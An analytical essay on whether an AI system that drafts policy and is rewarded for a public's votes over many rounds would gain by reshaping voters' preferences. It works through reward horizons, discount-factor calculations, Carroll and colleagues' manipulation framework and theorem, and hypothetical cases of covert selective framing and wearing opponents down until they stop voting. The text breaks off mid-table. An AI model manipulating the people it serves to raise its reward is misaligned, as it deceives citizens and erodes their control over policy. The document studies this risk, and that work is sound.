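# Would an AI that repeatedly drafts policy for the same public gain by reshaping that public's preferences?

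## A policy drafter, a public with a veto, and many rounds

A policy drafter is an AI system that writes policy proposals for a public to vote on. Governments already use language models to help write bills and regulations, and researchers have trained small experimental systems to design rules that people will vote for. Suppose someone combined the two, rewarded the system for winning votes, and had it repeatedly send proposals to the same people. The drafter could win more votes by fitting its proposals to what citizens already want, which is called preference accommodation. It could also change what citizens want, believe or expect so that later proposals pass more easily, which is called preference shaping.

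Very little research directly studies this case. Most of the relevant work comes from studies of recommender systems (software that picks what a user sees next on a video site or news feed), political science models of who controls a ballot, and experiments on persuasion.

### One round, and then another

In a hypothetical city, an AI drafter writes the local ordinances. Parking in the centre is free. The drafter proposes charging one dollar an hour and attaches a page explaining why the charge is a good idea. Residents then vote. If a majority votes yes, the charge takes effect. Otherwise the status quo, free parking, remains in force. Either way, the result is logged as reward, the number that the drafter is trained to increase. That completes one round, and next month the drafter writes another ordinance for the same residents.

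The explanation matters as much as the ordinance because the same system writes both the ballot question and the case for answering it one way. The same residents vote each month, so whatever they picked up from March's explanation, or got used to under March's ordinance, is still with them in April. Machine-learning researchers use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the people or data it later faces.

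### Reward, strategy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that fits this setting. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Training does this by adjusting the system's strategy, the rule by which it chooses an action given what it has observed. (Textbooks call this rule a "policy", which would be confusing in a discussion of public policy.) For the drafter, an action is a proposal plus its explanation, and the observations might include past votes, polls and letters from residents. The reward is the only feedback the system gets, and nobody tells it which ordinances are good.

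An action can also affect rewards that arrive later, so whoever sets up the training has to decide how much those count. The horizon is the number of future rounds that count toward the reward for what the drafter does now. A common way to set it is discounting: the trainers pick a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and shrink each later reward by one more multiple of it. The total that training pushes upward is then

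r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the present round, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. With γ at 0, only today's vote counts. With γ at 0.9, a vote ten rounds away still carries about a third of the weight of today's.

Suppose an AI drafts ordinances over three rounds, and its reward is the percentage of yes votes. It could fit every ordinance to current opinion and win 60 per cent each time. Or it could use its first explanation to change residents' minds about parking in general. That explanation would make a weaker case for the ordinance on the ballot, so the AI would win 54 per cent in the first round, but it would win 64 per cent in each of the next two.

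| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total, γ = 0.5 | Total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit current opinion | 60 | 60 | 60 | 105.0 | 162.6 |
| Change opinion first | 54 | 64 | 64 | 102.0 | 163.4 |

The figures are invented, but they show that a setting residents never see can determine which strategy scores higher. With the same residents and ordinances, the accommodating strategy scores higher at 0.5 and the shaping strategy does at 0.9.

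### Three meanings of "rewarded for approval"

The reward in the example was the share of votes, but it could have been something else. The choice of reward changes what the drafter can gain by changing people's preferences.

Suppose that 70 per cent of residents would vote for a charge of 50 cents, 51 per cent for a dollar and 35 per cent for two dollars. Under a *pass-count* reward, the drafter scores one point for each proposal that passes and nothing for each that fails, so the 50-cent and one-dollar charges would each earn one point. The result depends on the median voter, whose preferred policy has half the public on either side and whose vote therefore decides a majority. Support beyond a majority is useful only in case the drafter's forecast is wrong.

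A *vote-share* reward equals the fraction of residents who vote yes. The 50-cent charge earns 0.70, the dollar charge 0.51, and even the two-dollar charge, which fails, earns 0.35. Winning over one more resident adds as much to the reward in a landslide as in a close race, so the drafter has a reason to change every resident's mind, including a committed opponent's if that takes little effort.

Under a *policy-goal* reward, the trainers want an outcome and need votes to get it. Say they want less traffic and score the drafter by the size of the parking charge in force, up to two dollars. The best it can do this month is propose a one-dollar charge, since residents would veto a two-dollar charge and parking would be free. Residents' opinions about parking are all that keep the drafter from getting the full reward.

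A drafter rewarded for pass count or vote share can score highly without changing anyone's mind by proposing ordinances that nobody objects to, such as repainting the benches. In the last case, the drafter has a policy goal that the public opposes, and it can't achieve that goal with such ordinances, since repainting benches doesn't affect traffic.

### What a veto does not give

Residents who can only vote yes or no are choosing between the draft and the status quo. Perhaps most of them would like the first hour free and two dollars an hour after that, but they can't get it unless the drafter proposes it. Voting down the dollar charge brings back free parking, and the tally doesn't show how many residents found the charge too high and how many found it too low. Political scientists use the agenda-setter model to work out how much power this gives whoever writes the proposal, which depends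 heavily on how bad the status quo is.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more hopeful picture of people who do not write their own laws. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he argued that citizens can act as "editors of the laws and policies" that their representatives author. On his account, newspaper editors control what appears in the paper in three ways. They have *virtual* control over every article because they could have stepped in, so they share responsibility for what they let through. They have *inhibitory* control when writers anticipate their reactions and censor themselves. They have *interventional* control when they reject an article, amend it or negotiate changes with its author.

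A public with only a veto is a poor editor by this standard, because it can reject policies but cannot amend or negotiate them. It also lacks half of the system Pettit had in mind. He distinguished false negatives, where government overlooks an option that the public's shared reasons would support, from false positives, where it adopts one that those reasons do not support, usually because a faction or an elite gains from it. Elections guard against false negatives because rival candidates have to look for popular ideas. Challenges through courts, tribunals and ombudsmen guard against false positives. Individuals and minorities can bring these challenges, which matters because the majority may itself be the faction. A lone drafter has no rival looking for the ordinance it failed to write, and a majority vote offers little protection to people the majority is willing to burden.

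Pettit was writing about elected representatives, and he thought government by plebiscite both infeasible and bad for deliberation, so applying his idea to a drafter takes it beyond the setting he had in mind. But it does show a weakness in the veto. Virtual and inhibitory control do not require citizens to do anything. Pettit's test is whether the government would have acted differently had the people's views been different. Meeting that test gives the public control only if their views do not come from the drafter. If twenty rounds of explanations have left residents content with whatever the drafter produces, they will stop voting no, and the voting record will look the same as if the drafter had learned to respect their views.

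Politicians have long gained by reshaping what the public wants. One of Pettit's examples is criminal sentencing. A lenient regime may be working well, but sooner or later someone who received a light sentence will commit a terrible crime, and a politician can stir up public passion for harsher punishment by publicizing it. He pointed to the 1988 US presidential campaign, in which George Bush used a crime by a furloughed prisoner against Michael Dukakis, then governor of Massachusetts. Pettit proposed giving such decisions to commissions independent of anyone seeking re-election.

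### AI in lawmaking in 2026

No city has a drafter like the one above, but AI drafting has become ordinary office work. In the US Congress, staffers and outside groups write bills with the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, relayed Politico's reporting on the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text. The office prepared 30,494 bills in a single two-year Congress. A person who has advised it said that it now spends more time repairing AI drafts than it would spend writing the bills from scratch.

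Federal agencies, which write binding regulations under the laws Congress passes, have gone further, at least in ambition. ProPublica reported that a presenter told Department of Transportation staff that Google's Gemini model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. According to Ascher (2026), the department's general counsel thought it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that critics worry decisions made this way will be harder to explain and defend.

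Agencies also use AI to read public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each comment on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral. An approval reward would need roughly this kind of score as its input, though there is no report of an agency using one to train a drafting model.

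Other parts of a round also exist, in separate tools. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, interviewed a Vermont legislator who uses language models to write plain explanations of bills for constituents. The article also describes PolicyNote, a commercial product that helps draft legislation and forecasts whether bills will pass. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of the explanatory notes that accompany a bill.

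California Assembly member Maggy Krell announced a constitutional amendment, to be introduced on December 7, 2026, that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in the writing of laws. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reported that a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgement in making it, but that Krell did not explain how anyone would establish this. The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then voter approval. Because it concerns who decides, whether an AI drafter would comply if every proposal went to a public vote depends on whether a yes-or-no vote counts as making the decision.

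In all of these uses, a legislator or official stands between the model and the public, and citizens do not vote on the model's text.

### The nearest trained systems

The evidence on systems that do learn from votes comes from laboratory experiments. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, the players chose how many of their coins to put into a common fund, the fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution scheme shared it out. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained an AI to design the scheme that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Real players then tried the AI's scheme and a rival scheme, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The AI's scheme won 66.2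 per cent of the vote against equal shares for all, and 54.5 per cent against its strongest rival, which paid players according to the fraction of their coins they had put in.

The system seems to have accommodated people's preferences by finding a rule they liked. It also changed how they behaved, because the scheme returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. But it pressured players openly, through payoffs, and we can infer little from that about whether their idea of a fair scheme had changed.

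The follow-up system that Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) described in *HCMD-zero* used a vote-share reward, meaning its payoff depended on how many votes it received. Each group voted once, after two games of ten rounds, and the researchers recruited new groups for each cycle of data collection. A system that made its players more receptive to it would therefore have had no later vote from which to benefit. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *Deep mechanism design* and judged it to be largely at the proof-of-concept stage. They also described a planner that learned to "shepherd" simulated players toward stable outcomes in simple repeated games, so an AI can in principle learn to steer players, at least simulated ones.

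The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, comes closer in one respect, because it writes text and the same people vote on it twice. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Up to five people write down their opinions on a question such as lowering the voting age. One model generates candidate group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The group criticizes the winner of this simulated election, and the system makes a second attempt. Groups ended up less divided than they began, so some people had changed their minds. The researchers found no statistical relationship between those changes and bias in the statements. But the statements are opinions, not laws, the process stops after two rounds, and the training described in the paper does not reward an early statement for votes that a later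 one wins.

This case is hypothetical, since no published account appears to describe a system rewarded for the same public's approval over many rounds of real policy.

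## Serving preferences, changing minds and changing the electorate

Political parties are in something like the drafter's position, because they put proposals to the same public at one election after another and need its votes. In what was for a long time the leading theory of party competition, they could win those votes only by preference accommodation, which means moving their proposals toward what voters already want. Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), assumed that voters have fixed political preferences and vote for the party closest to them. Suppose the voters stand in a line from left to right, with two parties among them. A party that steps toward the middle gains some of the voters between it and its rival, and it keeps the voters behind it because it is still the closer of the two. Both parties therefore end up beside the median voter.

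### What a party in power can do

Dunleavy and Ward (1981), in *Exogenous Voter Preferences and Parties with State Power*, challenged the assumption that voters' preferences are exogenous, meaning fixed from outside the model. They argued that a party can also bring voters toward its own position (preference shaping). On Downs's own assumption that parties care only about winning, it is hard to see why a party that already runs the state would never use the state's powers to change what voters want.

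Downs, like the economist Milton Friedman, defended unrealistic assumptions by arguing that a theory should be judged by its predictions. Dunleavy and Ward answered that many different explanations can pass the same tests, which leaves no way to choose among them. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker had offered another defence in 1977, arguing that people's basic tastes stay the same while their circumstances change. On that view, a resident who comes to like the parking charge wanted quiet streets all along. Dunleavy and Ward objected that this only moves the fixed preferences to a deeper level of "basic needs". Anthropologists find that those vary between cultures too, so the theorist has to look for something deeper still, perhaps without end. Even if the defence worked, it would make little difference for a drafter, because the reward depends on how residents vote on the charge,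 and their votes have changed whether or not their deepest needs have.

They also drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that voters combine preference, analysis and moral judgement to form a new state of mind, rather than looking up a preference they already hold. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the drafter will simply serve existing opinion, because on some questions there may be none yet. Many residents, for example, will have no opinion about kerbside pricing until they read the explanation.

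A governing party can shape preferences by changing people's circumstances, according to Dunleavy's later version of the argument, which Hindmoor summarizes in a textbook chapter on Downs. British surveys show that people who rent council houses (homes owned by the local authority), belong to a trade union or work in the public sector are more likely to place themselves on the left. A right-wing government can therefore shrink these groups by selling council houses to their tenants, privatizing firms, reducing the powers of unions and giving larger tax breaks to private schools. Some of the people affected may then change their idea of a good society. The 1981 article also refers to work on quicker methods, such as raising new issues, particularly in foreign policy, or making existing ones more prominent.

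Stubager (2003), in *Preference-shaping*, tested the theory on Britain's Conservative governments of 1979 to 1992 and found little support for it. The theory is also about parties, which have opponents. When a government sells council houses, the opposition can argue against the sale and promise to reverse it. The drafter in the parking example has no such rival, but it has fewer powers than a government. It can write explanations, but it can change how residents live only through ordinances they have voted for.

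### Who votes, and what they vote for

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a similar idea in machine learning. Its example is a system that recommends content and gets a higher score the better it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by making better predictions, or by recommending content that changes users so that they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes of the second kind. A crash-prediction program trained in summer will encounter snowy roads in winter, but that shift is not auto-induced, because the program did not cause the snow.

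Krueger and colleagues distinguished two forms of shift. Let x describe a person and y what that person chooses. A *covariate shift* changes P(x), the mix of people the system deals with. In their example, a media outlet's inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. A *concept shift* changes P(y|x), the choices that a given kind of person makes. For instance, seeing a fake news story makes people more likely to think it accurate, and so presumably more interested in similar stories.

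For a drafter, x could be whether a resident drives to work and y could be a yes or no vote. The share of yes votes is then

P(yes) = Σₓ P(x) · P(yes | x)

which means taking each kind of resident, multiplying their share of the voters by their rate of support, and adding up the results. The drafter can raise the total by changing either factor. Suppose 1,000 residents vote on the parking charge, and 600 of them drive.

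| | Drivers as a share of voters | Yes among drivers | Yes among non-drivers | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 40% | 70% | 52% |
| A third of drivers stop voting | 50% | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| One driver in twenty switches to yes | 60% | 45% | 70% | 55% |

In these invented figures, a reward based on the share of ballots cast would be the same for both changes. The second row assumes that supporters and opponents among the drivers give up at the same rate, but opponents are more likely to give up because they keep losing. If 60 drivers who oppose the charge stop voting and nobody else does, support among the drivers who still vote rises from 40 to 44 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the results by group would conclude that drivers were warming to the charge, though none had changed their mind. To see what had happened, the city would need to know how the drivers who stopped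 voting had felt about the charge.

Human politicians have tried both to change voters' minds and to change the electorate, sometimes in the same area of policy. Selling a council house to its tenant may change how that tenant votes. Conservative politicians in Britain also used housing policy to remove Labour-voting council tenants from their districts, as Chou and Dancygier recount in *Why Parties Displace Their Voters*. An AI drafting policy could have a similar effect without moving anybody, if enough opponents decided that voting was no longer worthwhile.

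Krueger and colleagues judge such shifts by whether they are aligned with the designers' goal. They give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted collisions don't happen, so the system has changed its own data. Its designers wanted that change, because their goal was fewer collisions. A news recommender, however, is supposed to predict the interests its users already have, so changing those interests is a way of cheating.

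The test is harder to apply to a drafter, because people may disagree about the goal. An explanation that makes residents fonder of buses helps if the goal is less traffic, but if the goal is to give residents the ordinances they already want, it changes their preferences instead of serving them. Drivers agree that they don't want to crash, but residents vote on questions such as how much traffic a city should put up with.

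### What changes inside a citizen

A concept shift means only that similar people now vote differently. The drafter could have caused it by changing their values, factual beliefs, expectations, or the habits and interests they formed under an enacted policy.

*Values* are what a resident cares about and how much, such as how she weighs quiet streets against a short walk from the car. If an explanation persuades her to give quiet streets more weight, nobody could tell from a traffic count whether she was right to do so. *Factual beliefs* are about what an ordinance would do, such as how many people would take the bus or where the money would go. Someone can check these, at least in principle, so a drafter that spreads false ones leaves evidence.

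*Expectations* are beliefs about what is coming. They need separate treatment because the drafter partly controls whether they come true. If residents expect a defeated charge to reappear next month, the drafter can prove them right by proposing it again. Expectations also set the reference point, the outcome against which a citizen feels a proposal as a gain or a loss. A one-dollar parking charge feels like a gain to someone who expected to pay two dollars and a loss to someone who expected to park for free.

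*Habits and interests* develop once a policy is in force. After a year of charges, one resident has sold his car and another has opened a private garage, which would lose customers if street parking became free again. Their values and their beliefs about traffic may be the same as before, but both now have something to lose if the charge ends. Lindvall and Rueda (2018) endorse the view that social policies also change the preferences of pivotal groups of voters, so that welfare states shape political competition as well as being shaped by it. But a new interest doesn't always change a vote. Research described on an LSE blog found that owning assets made people more likely to support the centre-right only where the parties were far enough apart on economic policy.

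A drafter can change values, beliefs and expectations with words alone, even if its proposal fails, but it can create new habits and interests only after winning a vote.

A single explanation may do several of these things at once. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a person's preferences and beliefs are hard to separate cleanly, and that an AI system may not represent them separately at all. A yes vote doesn't distinguish them, but a survey could do somewhat better by asking residents what they think the charge would do, and then whether they would support it if it did exactly that. If only the first answer has changed since last year, the drafter has probably changed residents' beliefs but not their values.

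### Influence and manipulation

A drafter influences citizens whenever their preferences depart from the baseline, the course they would have taken without the drafter. Preference shaping is influence that wins approval, and it includes honest persuasion. Manipulation is a narrower notion than influence, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition might use, mainly with recommender systems and language models in mind, but they do not settle on one definition.

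A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Such an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system that has one may never learn to act on it if it has too little data or capacity, and an untrained system could in principle produce a manipulative message by chance.

*Intent* separates accidents of that sort from a reliable pattern. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective, and they stress that they are not claiming the system has a mind. One test for intent is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could try the drafter on simulated residents who remember its explanations and on others who forget them as soon as they have voted. If the drafter tries to influence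 later ballots only when residents can remember, it has something like intent in this sense.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and they may fail to resist it. Residents know that the page attached to the parking charge argues for a yes vote, but they may not know that its author chose the argument to make next year's congestion charge easier to pass. Asking them is an unreliable test, since people tend to agree when someone suggests that a system has changed their behaviour.

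The last feature is *harm*. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. It is better to compare her with the baseline than with how she was at the start, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news recommender keeps them informed. But nobody can observe the baseline directly, and if the drafter has changed a resident's values, it is unclear whether her old or new values should decide if she is better off.

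### Three hard cases

Suppose the drafter truthfully explains that much of the traffic in the centre consists of people looking for a free space. Many residents who didn't know this now support the charge. Their beliefs and votes have changed, so this is a concept shift and a case of preference shaping, but it would be strange to object to it. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, so they would often rather remove a system's incentive to change preferences than give it an incentive to preserve them. A drafter rewarded for preserving opinion would have a reason to withhold the fact about traffic.

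But an explanation can be dishonest even if every sentence in it is true. The drafter may have a hundred true facts and room for five. If it leaves out the night-shift nurses who have no bus home, residents can be badly misled about the charge as a whole. They can't see which facts the drafter discarded, so the selection can be covert even when every fact is public.

A successful trial raises a different problem, because support can rise for reasons other than learning. The city charges for parking for six months, spaces become easier to find, and support goes from 45 to 60 per cent. Part of that rise is learning, since residents have seen what the charge does and can judge it better than from any explanation. Part of it may come from people like the man who sold his car and the woman who opened a garage, who would vote to keep the charge even if the trial had taught them nothing. The city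 could estimate how much is learning by surveying people who followed the results closely but never had to rearrange their lives, such as residents who neither drive nor own a business in the centre.

It also matters how easily the city can go back. If the council can end the trial by covering the meters, residents are still choosing between the two policies on their merits. If the ordinance had the council build a café terrace on half of the old parking spaces, going back would cost more, and some of the 60 per cent may be voting to avoid that cost. This is done openly and may do no harm. It is close to what Dunleavy and Ward had in mind, where those in power change people's situation and let their opinions follow.

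In the last case, the drafter proposes a parking charge every month for a year, with small changes each time. Opponents turn out and defeat the early versions in January, February and March, but by autumn many have stopped voting, and the charge passes in October. Few residents have changed their views on parking, but the mix of people who vote has changed, which is a covariate shift. The opponents who stopped voting also changed their expectations, because they came to believe that voting no would only postpone the charge.

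Under a definition of manipulation that requires covertness, the drafter might not count as manipulative, because every proposal was public and the opponents probably understood that they were being worn down. But Carroll and colleagues note that some philosophers treat pressure as a form of manipulation, and on that view the drafter's openness would be no excuse. The same series of ballots also has a possible innocent explanation, since the drafter may have been revising the charge to meet objections. The number of votes on each side would help distinguish the two. No votes fall in either case, but yes votes rise if revision is winning people over and stay where they were if opponents are only giving up.

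## When reshaping voters pays

Residents voted down the parking charge nine times before passing it in October. A drafter rewarded for every proposal that passes would miss out on reward with each defeat, because it could have proposed repainting the benches that month and won. Wearing residents down earns more reward only if later wins make up for the early defeats. The same is true of any other way of changing voters that leads to defeats at first.

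The argument that a drafter would gain by changing voters has four premises:

1. The reward counts votes in later rounds.
2. What the drafter does now changes how citizens vote later.
3. Some states of public opinion yield more approval than others, even if the drafter writes the best proposals it can for each.
4. The extra approval is worth more than what the drafter gives up to get it.

If all four are true, the highest-scoring strategy reshapes the public. Whether training would actually produce that strategy is a separate question.

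### Later rounds and later votes

A system can take the future into account even if no one chose a long horizon for it. Setting the drafter's discount factor to 0 therefore may not make the first premise false, even though next month's vote no longer counts toward its reward and so gives it no direct incentive to influence next month's voters. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, discuss YouTube's recommender as it worked in 2016. The recommender chose one video at a time without planning, but it picked the video it predicted would lead to the longest viewing session. They argue that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, it moves toward the same strategy as a system that plans ahead, provided its predictions are accurate enough.

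A city could accidentally reward an AI drafter for reshaping residents' preferences. Suppose the city scores each ordinance by how satisfied residents are with the council a year later. Although the AI chooses one ordinance at a time, the score for an ordinance drafted in March would include any effect the explanation of it had on residents' opinions over the next twelve months.

The second premise is an empirical claim about people, and it can fail if they notice their preferences being reshaped and respond. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model of people whose opinions drift as a recommender feeds them content. In the model, users who react by clicking less can prevent the drift in the long run, although they eventually stop clicking altogether. Those who care about keeping their original opinions do better this way than by continuing to click.

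Residents could protect themselves in a similar way by not reading the drafter's explanations, but an ordinance in force will change their habits whether or not they pay attention to it. Withdrawing is also a weaker threat here, because a recommender loses clicks when a suspicious user leaves, while a drafter rewarded for its share of the ballots cast does better when suspicious residents stop voting.

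### A reward function that can change

Most reinforcement learning assumes a fixed rule for how good each outcome is, which leaves no room for people who change their minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same assumption in current methods for training AI systems to follow human values. Some methods fix a set of values as the target, and others aim at whatever preferences the system has inferred for a user so far. Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption. Their model, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

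M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations the world can be in. For the drafter, a situation would be the ordinances in force. Θ is the set of states of mind a person can be in, which cover beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person in state of mind θ, leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a and the resulting change from s to s′.

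Because the same event can get different ratings from different states of mind, there is no total to maximize until someone decides whose ratings to use. One choice is the *real-time reward* objective, under which the person rates each step as they are at that step:

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to the horizon H

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven other objectives, such as always using the person's initial ratings. A reward made of votes is a real-time reward unless the designers change that, because residents who vote in October vote on the preferences they have in October. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about recommenders that learn from clicks. Their model covers one person and an AI assistant, but they suggest that θ could stand for the combined preferences of a society, and applying the model to a policy drafter requires that reading.

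They also define when an objective gives an AI a reason to change people. The baseline is π₀, the strategy of doing nothing, and a strategy π influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the path that the person's state of mind takes:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

An *influence incentive* exists if every optimal strategy changes people from how they would otherwise have been. A single optimal strategy that leaves them unchanged is enough to rule out the incentive.

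The definition is also broad because it includes side effects. Suppose a drafter proposes a parking charge only because residents already want one, and some of them later sell their cars and come to like the charge more. If every optimal strategy includes that charge, the drafter has an influence incentive, even though it won votes by giving residents what they already wanted. The definition also treats a tiny change in preferences the same as a huge one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) replaces this yes-or-no test with a measure of the distance between people's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline, added up over time. A designer could then limit both the total and the size of any single step.

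### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown another at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences.

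| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Keep showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the system scores highest by converting Bob and keeping him converted, even though he strongly opposed this when he held his original opinions. His objection counts only once in the total, as a loss of 100, and he gives every later rating after he has stopped objecting.

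If Bob had rated the first showing at −1,000, the point at which converting him becomes worthwhile would move from three steps to thirteen, but it wouldn't disappear. One could argue that he would have given that rating if he really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare this argument to strategic voting and point out that the converted Bob could inflate his ratings too, and so on without end. Residents can't even inflate their objections, because a "no" from someone who is appalled counts the same as a "no" from someone who is mildly annoyed. Strong objections to being reshaped therefore lose the drafter no more votes than weak ones.

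We also can't tell from the arithmetic whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with identical numbers, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana off the couch. She dislikes the first nudge but wants more once she has some energy. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana.

### What the theorem proves

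Bob's case is a single example with convenient numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result, Theorem 1. It covers cases with finitely many situations and actions, where nothing happens by chance and a person has one of two states of mind, the original (θ₀) or a changed one (θ₁). The person changes only if the AI takes a particular action, and can't change back.

Let r̄ be the average reward per round in the very long run, with no discounting. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s′ the situation just after the change, and let N be the set of strategies that never cause it. The condition is that for some strategy π and some positive number ε,

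r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π_N, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all strategies π_N in N. In words, the AI can do better on average with the changed person than it could ever do with the original one. If so, there is some horizon beyond which every optimal strategy changes the person.

To prove this, suppose the AI takes the quickest route to the change and then follows the good strategy. It may lose a lot of reward on the way, but that loss is fixed, while its advantage afterwards grows by more than ε per round on average. Over enough rounds, the advantage exceeds the loss. The model is finite, so there are only finitely many deterministic strategies in N, and some horizon is long enough for the AI to beat them all.

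The condition does not include the cost of changing the person. That cost affects only how long the horizon has to be, which the theorem does not estimate. For a drafter, a "sufficiently large" horizon could mean six ballots or six thousand.

The assumptions are also much stricter than the conditions in any real city. A public has more than two states of mind, votes depend partly on chance, and people drift back to their old opinions. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system stops. The theorem therefore shows that the third premise can be enough to create an incentive, given a long enough horizon and a change that lasts. We have to put specific numbers into the model to learn anything about a drafter with a realistic number of rounds.

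### How many rounds it takes

Suppose a drafter's proposals pass with probability 0.5 if it fits them to current opinion. It could instead spend three rounds on explanations meant to change how residents think about traffic in general. Those explanations make a poor case for the ordinances on the ballot, so the probability falls to 0.3 in those rounds. From the fourth round on, it is 0.8. If the reward is the number of proposals that pass, each probability is also the expected reward for that round. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured them for any real drafter.

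| Rounds | Fit current opinion | Change opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

The drafter gives up 0.2 in each of the first three rounds, 0.6 in total, and gains 0.3 in every round after that. It breaks even after five rounds, so it comes out ahead only if its horizon is at least six rounds. That is half a year if the city votes monthly, but six years if it votes annually, which is longer than the term of most mayors.

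With unlimited rounds and a discount factor g, the loss is 0.2(1 + g + g²) and the gain is 0.3(g³ + g⁴ + …). Summing both series and multiplying by (1 − g) gives the condition

0.3g³ > 0.2(1 − g³)

which simplifies to g³ > 0.4, or g above about 0.74. This is not a very patient drafter. At a discount factor of 0.74, a vote ten rounds away carries only about 5 per cent of the weight of today's.

The same calculation works for other numbers. If shaping takes k rounds, and the drafter loses c in each of them and gains b in every later round, shaping benefits the drafter when gᵏ > c / (b + c). The number of rounds matters a great deal because it is an exponent. If the same campaign took six rounds instead of three, the drafter would need a discount factor above about 0.86. An explanation might also shift opinion without losing any votes on the current ordinance. Then c is 0, and shaping benefits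 any drafter that gives later votes any weight.

The calculation so far assumes that the gain lasts forever, which favors the drafter. Now suppose it fades by a fraction d each round as residents forget the explanations or hear other views. With no discounting, the drafter gains 0.3 in the first round after the campaign, then 0.3(1 − d), then 0.3(1 − d)², and so on. The total is 0.3/d, which exceeds the 0.6 the drafter gives up for the campaign only if d is below 0.5. If more than half of the effect disappears each round, the drafter never recovers the 0.6, however many rounds follow, and repeating the campaign repeats the loss unless the drafter has to give up less for later campaigns.

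The effects of fading and discounting compound. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain has to fade by less than about a third each round for the AI to benefit from reshaping voters. How long persuasion lasts is therefore one of the most important things to find out about a real public, perhaps more important than the size of its initial effect.

The fading case also shows that the condition in Theorem 1 isn't necessary. Once the gain has faded to nothing, the reshaped public is no better for the drafter than the original one, so the long-run averages are equal and the theorem doesn't apply. But if d is 0.2, for example, the drafter still has a net gain of 0.9 points.

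### Why not just propose what people want?

The main objection is that a drafter can win votes more easily by finding out what residents want and proposing it. This sacrifices nothing in the current round, and a drafter that gets good at it has little left to gain from changing anyone's preferences.

The experiments by Koster and colleagues support the objection. Their AI's scheme for the investment game beat both the standard schemes and human competitors. The competitors were 61 former players, whom the researchers trained for about an hour to share out the money in ways that would win votes, and paid £2 per vote. Of the new players who tried both, 63.3 per cent preferred the AI's scheme. The AI did better than people had by accommodating the players' preferences.

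The strength of the objection depends on how well accommodation works. The next table keeps the same campaign, with three rounds at 0.3 and then 0.8, and varies only the probability that an accommodating proposal passes.

| Accommodating proposals pass with probability | Shaping pays from round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
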